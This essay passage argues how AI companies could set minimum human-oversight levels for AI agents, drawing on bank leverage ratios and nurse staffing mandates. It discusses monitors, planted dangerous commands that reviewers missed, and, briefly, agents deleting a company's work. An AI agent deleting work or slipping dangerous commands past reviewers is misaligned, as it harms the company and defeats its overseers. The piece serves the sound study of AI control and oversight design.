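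The US set minimums above 3% for its largest banks. Under a rule that regulators adopted in 2014, those banks' insured subsidiaries needed 6% to count as well capitalised. Critics said this discouraged banks from trading US government bonds, which are safe but earn little. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025), Miran, a Federal Reserve governor, argued that the leverage ratio should not be the binding constraint in ordinary times. *Whose leverage ratio is it anyway?* reports a Basel Committee study in which 59% of banks in Europe, but only 25% in the Americas, found the leverage ratio tighter than their other requirements.

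An outdated assumption about volume may have contributed. The Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025) records one commenter's view that US regulators had underestimated how much banks' safe assets would grow. When the bond market seized up in March 2020, the regulators temporarily excluded government bonds and central bank deposits from the denominator. The exemption ended on schedule a year later.

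In November 2025 the regulators relaxed the limit permanently. The requirement for the largest banks' subsidiaries is now at most 4%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025). The regulators expected overall capital to stay broadly unchanged, because requirements for the parent companies would fall by less than 2%. Two other governors opposed the change. In a dissent also titled *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025), Barr objected that the subsidiaries' requirements would fall by 28%, or $219 billion. He expected banks to pay out some of this capital and use more of it for riskier business. The leverage ratio exists to stop banks from gaming the risk-based rules, and he warned that weakening it gives them more reason to do so. In a third statement with the same title, Cook (2025) also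 objected to the size of the cut in the subsidiaries' requirements.

*Calibrating the leverage ratio* (2015) found considerable room to raise the international minimum from 3% to between 4% and 5%. Regulators with decades of data on bank failures still disagree about the right level, so an AI company shouldn't expect to get its own minimum right on the first attempt.

### What happened when hospitals had to hire nurses

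Research on nurse staffing is closer to the concern about AI reviewers because it examines what happens when each person has more to watch. A 2002 study of 168 Pennsylvania hospitals found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with a 7% increase in deaths after common operations. Two years later, California became the first US state to enforce minimum nurse staffing, with no more than five patients per nurse on general medical and surgical wards.

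*Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane et al., 2010) surveyed 22,336 hospital nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. On medical and surgical wards, California's nurses averaged 4.8 patients each, compared with 6.8 in New Jersey and 6.5 in Pennsylvania. Hospitals with fewer patients per nurse had lower death rates.

But hospitals with more nurses may also have better equipment and management. Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes*, tried to separate these effects by following California's hospitals before and after the law. Hospitals that had been over the limit cut the number of patients per nurse. Deaths among their patients who developed complications also fell, but so did such deaths at hospitals that had already met the standard. The study found no evidence that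 the law had reduced either these deaths or bedsores, its two measures of safety.

Minimum ratios had a better result in Queensland, Australia. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality*, compared 27 hospitals that had to meet minimum ratios from 2016 with 28 that did not. Two years later, the odds of a patient dying within 30 days had fallen by 11% in the hospitals with minimum ratios and risen by 7% in the others, though the rise could be due to chance. Having one fewer patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost. The hospitals were not assigned at random, and the state's health department helped pay for the study, but the comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a survey at a single point in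 time.

Hospitals in the two places may have complied differently. Of the California nurses Aiken and colleagues surveyed, 34% reported cuts in unlicensed care staff and 27% reported cuts in support such as cleaning and clerical work. Far fewer reported increases. If nurses had to take over those jobs, they may have had little extra time for each patient. *The labor market effects of California's minimum nurse staffing law* found that the law had no effect on the number of nurses in the state or the hours they worked in its hospitals, probably in part because some hospitals closed and others reclassified their workers.

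Meeting a minimum doesn't make every ward equally safe. In *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay* (2026), Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues studied 77,289 admissions to Japanese hospitals that all followed the same national staffing standard. They matched patients whose ward had fewer nursing hours than usual with similar patients whose ward did not. Of the patients on understaffed wards, 3.1% died in hospital, compared with 2.8% of the others. The difference appeared when wards were understaffed during the day but not in the evening or at night, so a single ratio for all hours could assign nurses to the hours when they help least.

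Emergency hiring only partly makes up for a staff shortage. Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2024), in *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission*, followed 626,313 admissions and found that filling gaps with temporary staff reduced the added risk of death but didn't remove it. An AI company that brings in temporary reviewers after a surge in use may also get only a partial benefit, because the reviewers won't know its systems well.

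### Fixed minimums and judgement

A fixed minimum for AI oversight would be easy to check and hard to dispute. The US banking regulators note that a leverage limit is useful when risk is difficult to measure, as it is with AI agents. But a minimum number of reviewer hours wouldn't account for the quality of the review. Paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted, yet all their hours would have counted towards such a minimum. A company could meet it most cheaply by hiring inexperienced people to click through alerts.

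A lab might also cut other safeguards to pay for more reviewers. In June 2026, California began requiring one nurse for every six adult patients in psychiatric hospitals. Six weeks later, a nurse told Becker's, in *Rebids, resignations and reshuffling*, that their hospital had cut the mental health counsellors on one unit from three to one. Hospital managers blamed the cost of the new nurses, but the nurses' union said the rule didn't require the cuts. An AI company might similarly move engineers from its sandbox to a review team, which would improve the ratio but weaken protection overall.

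A minimum ratio that treats all activity alike would have the same flaw as the leverage ratio, because a company at its limit could drop harmless work and take on more dangerous work without adding reviewers.

Relying on judgement avoids these problems, but a company under pressure may judge more leniently. Anthropic's policy once included fixed rules, such as devoting 1% of computing power to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. In October 2024 it replaced that figure with a more general requirement, because specific methods can become outdated. It also extended the normal interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over better ones. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic gave a sensible reason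 each time, but a company that reviews its limits often enough will usually be able to find a sensible reason to loosen them.

It is probably best to combine a fixed minimum with judgement, as banks do. A company could set the minimum for high-risk work only, as the share of planted attacks that reach a person in time to act. Unlike a count of review hours, this share would fall if the reviewers were inexperienced or the filter were weaker. Above the minimum, the company could use its judgement about where to spend reviewers' time. Since nobody knows where the minimum should be, it could start at the level the company has already accepted, and only the board, say, could lower it.

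The minimum ratio also needs an expiry date. California's law required regulators to review the nursing ratios after five years, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. For AI agents, even one year may be too long to wait for a review.

### Paying for oversight as use grows

A company could avoid many of these decisions by making its oversight budget grow automatically with deployment. Each team that runs agents would pay for the checking those agents need, so the cost would appear in the team's expansion plan rather than in another department's budget a year later.

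The oversight budget should grow with agent activity rather than with spending. Suppose a company sets aside 5% of what it spends on running agents for oversight. If activity grows eightfold while the price per token halves, spending and the oversight budget grow only fourfold. Monitors may also have become cheaper, but human reviewers haven't, so the budget buys half as much human review per token as before.

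Turning money into oversight also takes time. A company with ten reviewers for 9,000 actions a day would need 80 reviewers for 72,000 to keep spending 20 seconds on each action. Hiring and training the other 70 could take most of a year. The company therefore has to hire in advance, based on forecast use, or let high-risk use grow only as fast as its reviewers can handle. The second rule is strict and would waste money if the agents were becoming safer. A re-underwriting decision could then relax it, but the people who want to check less would have to provide evidence that this is safe.

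### Limits when rivals have none

A company can follow all of this and still lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Anthropic is unusually open about this problem in its policy. If it has a significant lead in developing models that can automate AI research, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such models has strong safety measures, it promises to match them. Anthropic makes no firm promise if rivals are close behind and careless, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. It argues that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace of development.

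That argument is much weaker for routine oversight than for halting development. Connecting a platform to a monitor or hiring one more reviewer costs little compared with training a model, and a company benefits from catching agents that delete its work. The argument becomes stronger when agents do most of a company's research, because capping their use then also slows development of the next model.

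A binding limit would have to come from someone who can impose it on every major developer. Anthropic suggests that outside bodies should decide which developers must make a safety case for their systems and whether that case is good enough, ideally with similar standards across countries. It says the world would benefit from having a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development as soon as possible. Large customers and insurers could act sooner by asking for oversight ratios in their contracts, but they can't control what a company does internally.

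Banking has the most developed version of such a system. An international committee agrees on minimum standards, and national regulators enforce them. But the US still loosened its stricter limits over the objections of two Federal Reserve governors. California's nursing ratios are a little more encouraging. When they took effect, the state could demand a plan from a hospital that broke them but couldn't fine it, yet the hospitals that had been over the limit reduced the number of patients per nurse. However, those hospitals competed mostly with others under the same law, while an AI company's rivals may be in another country.
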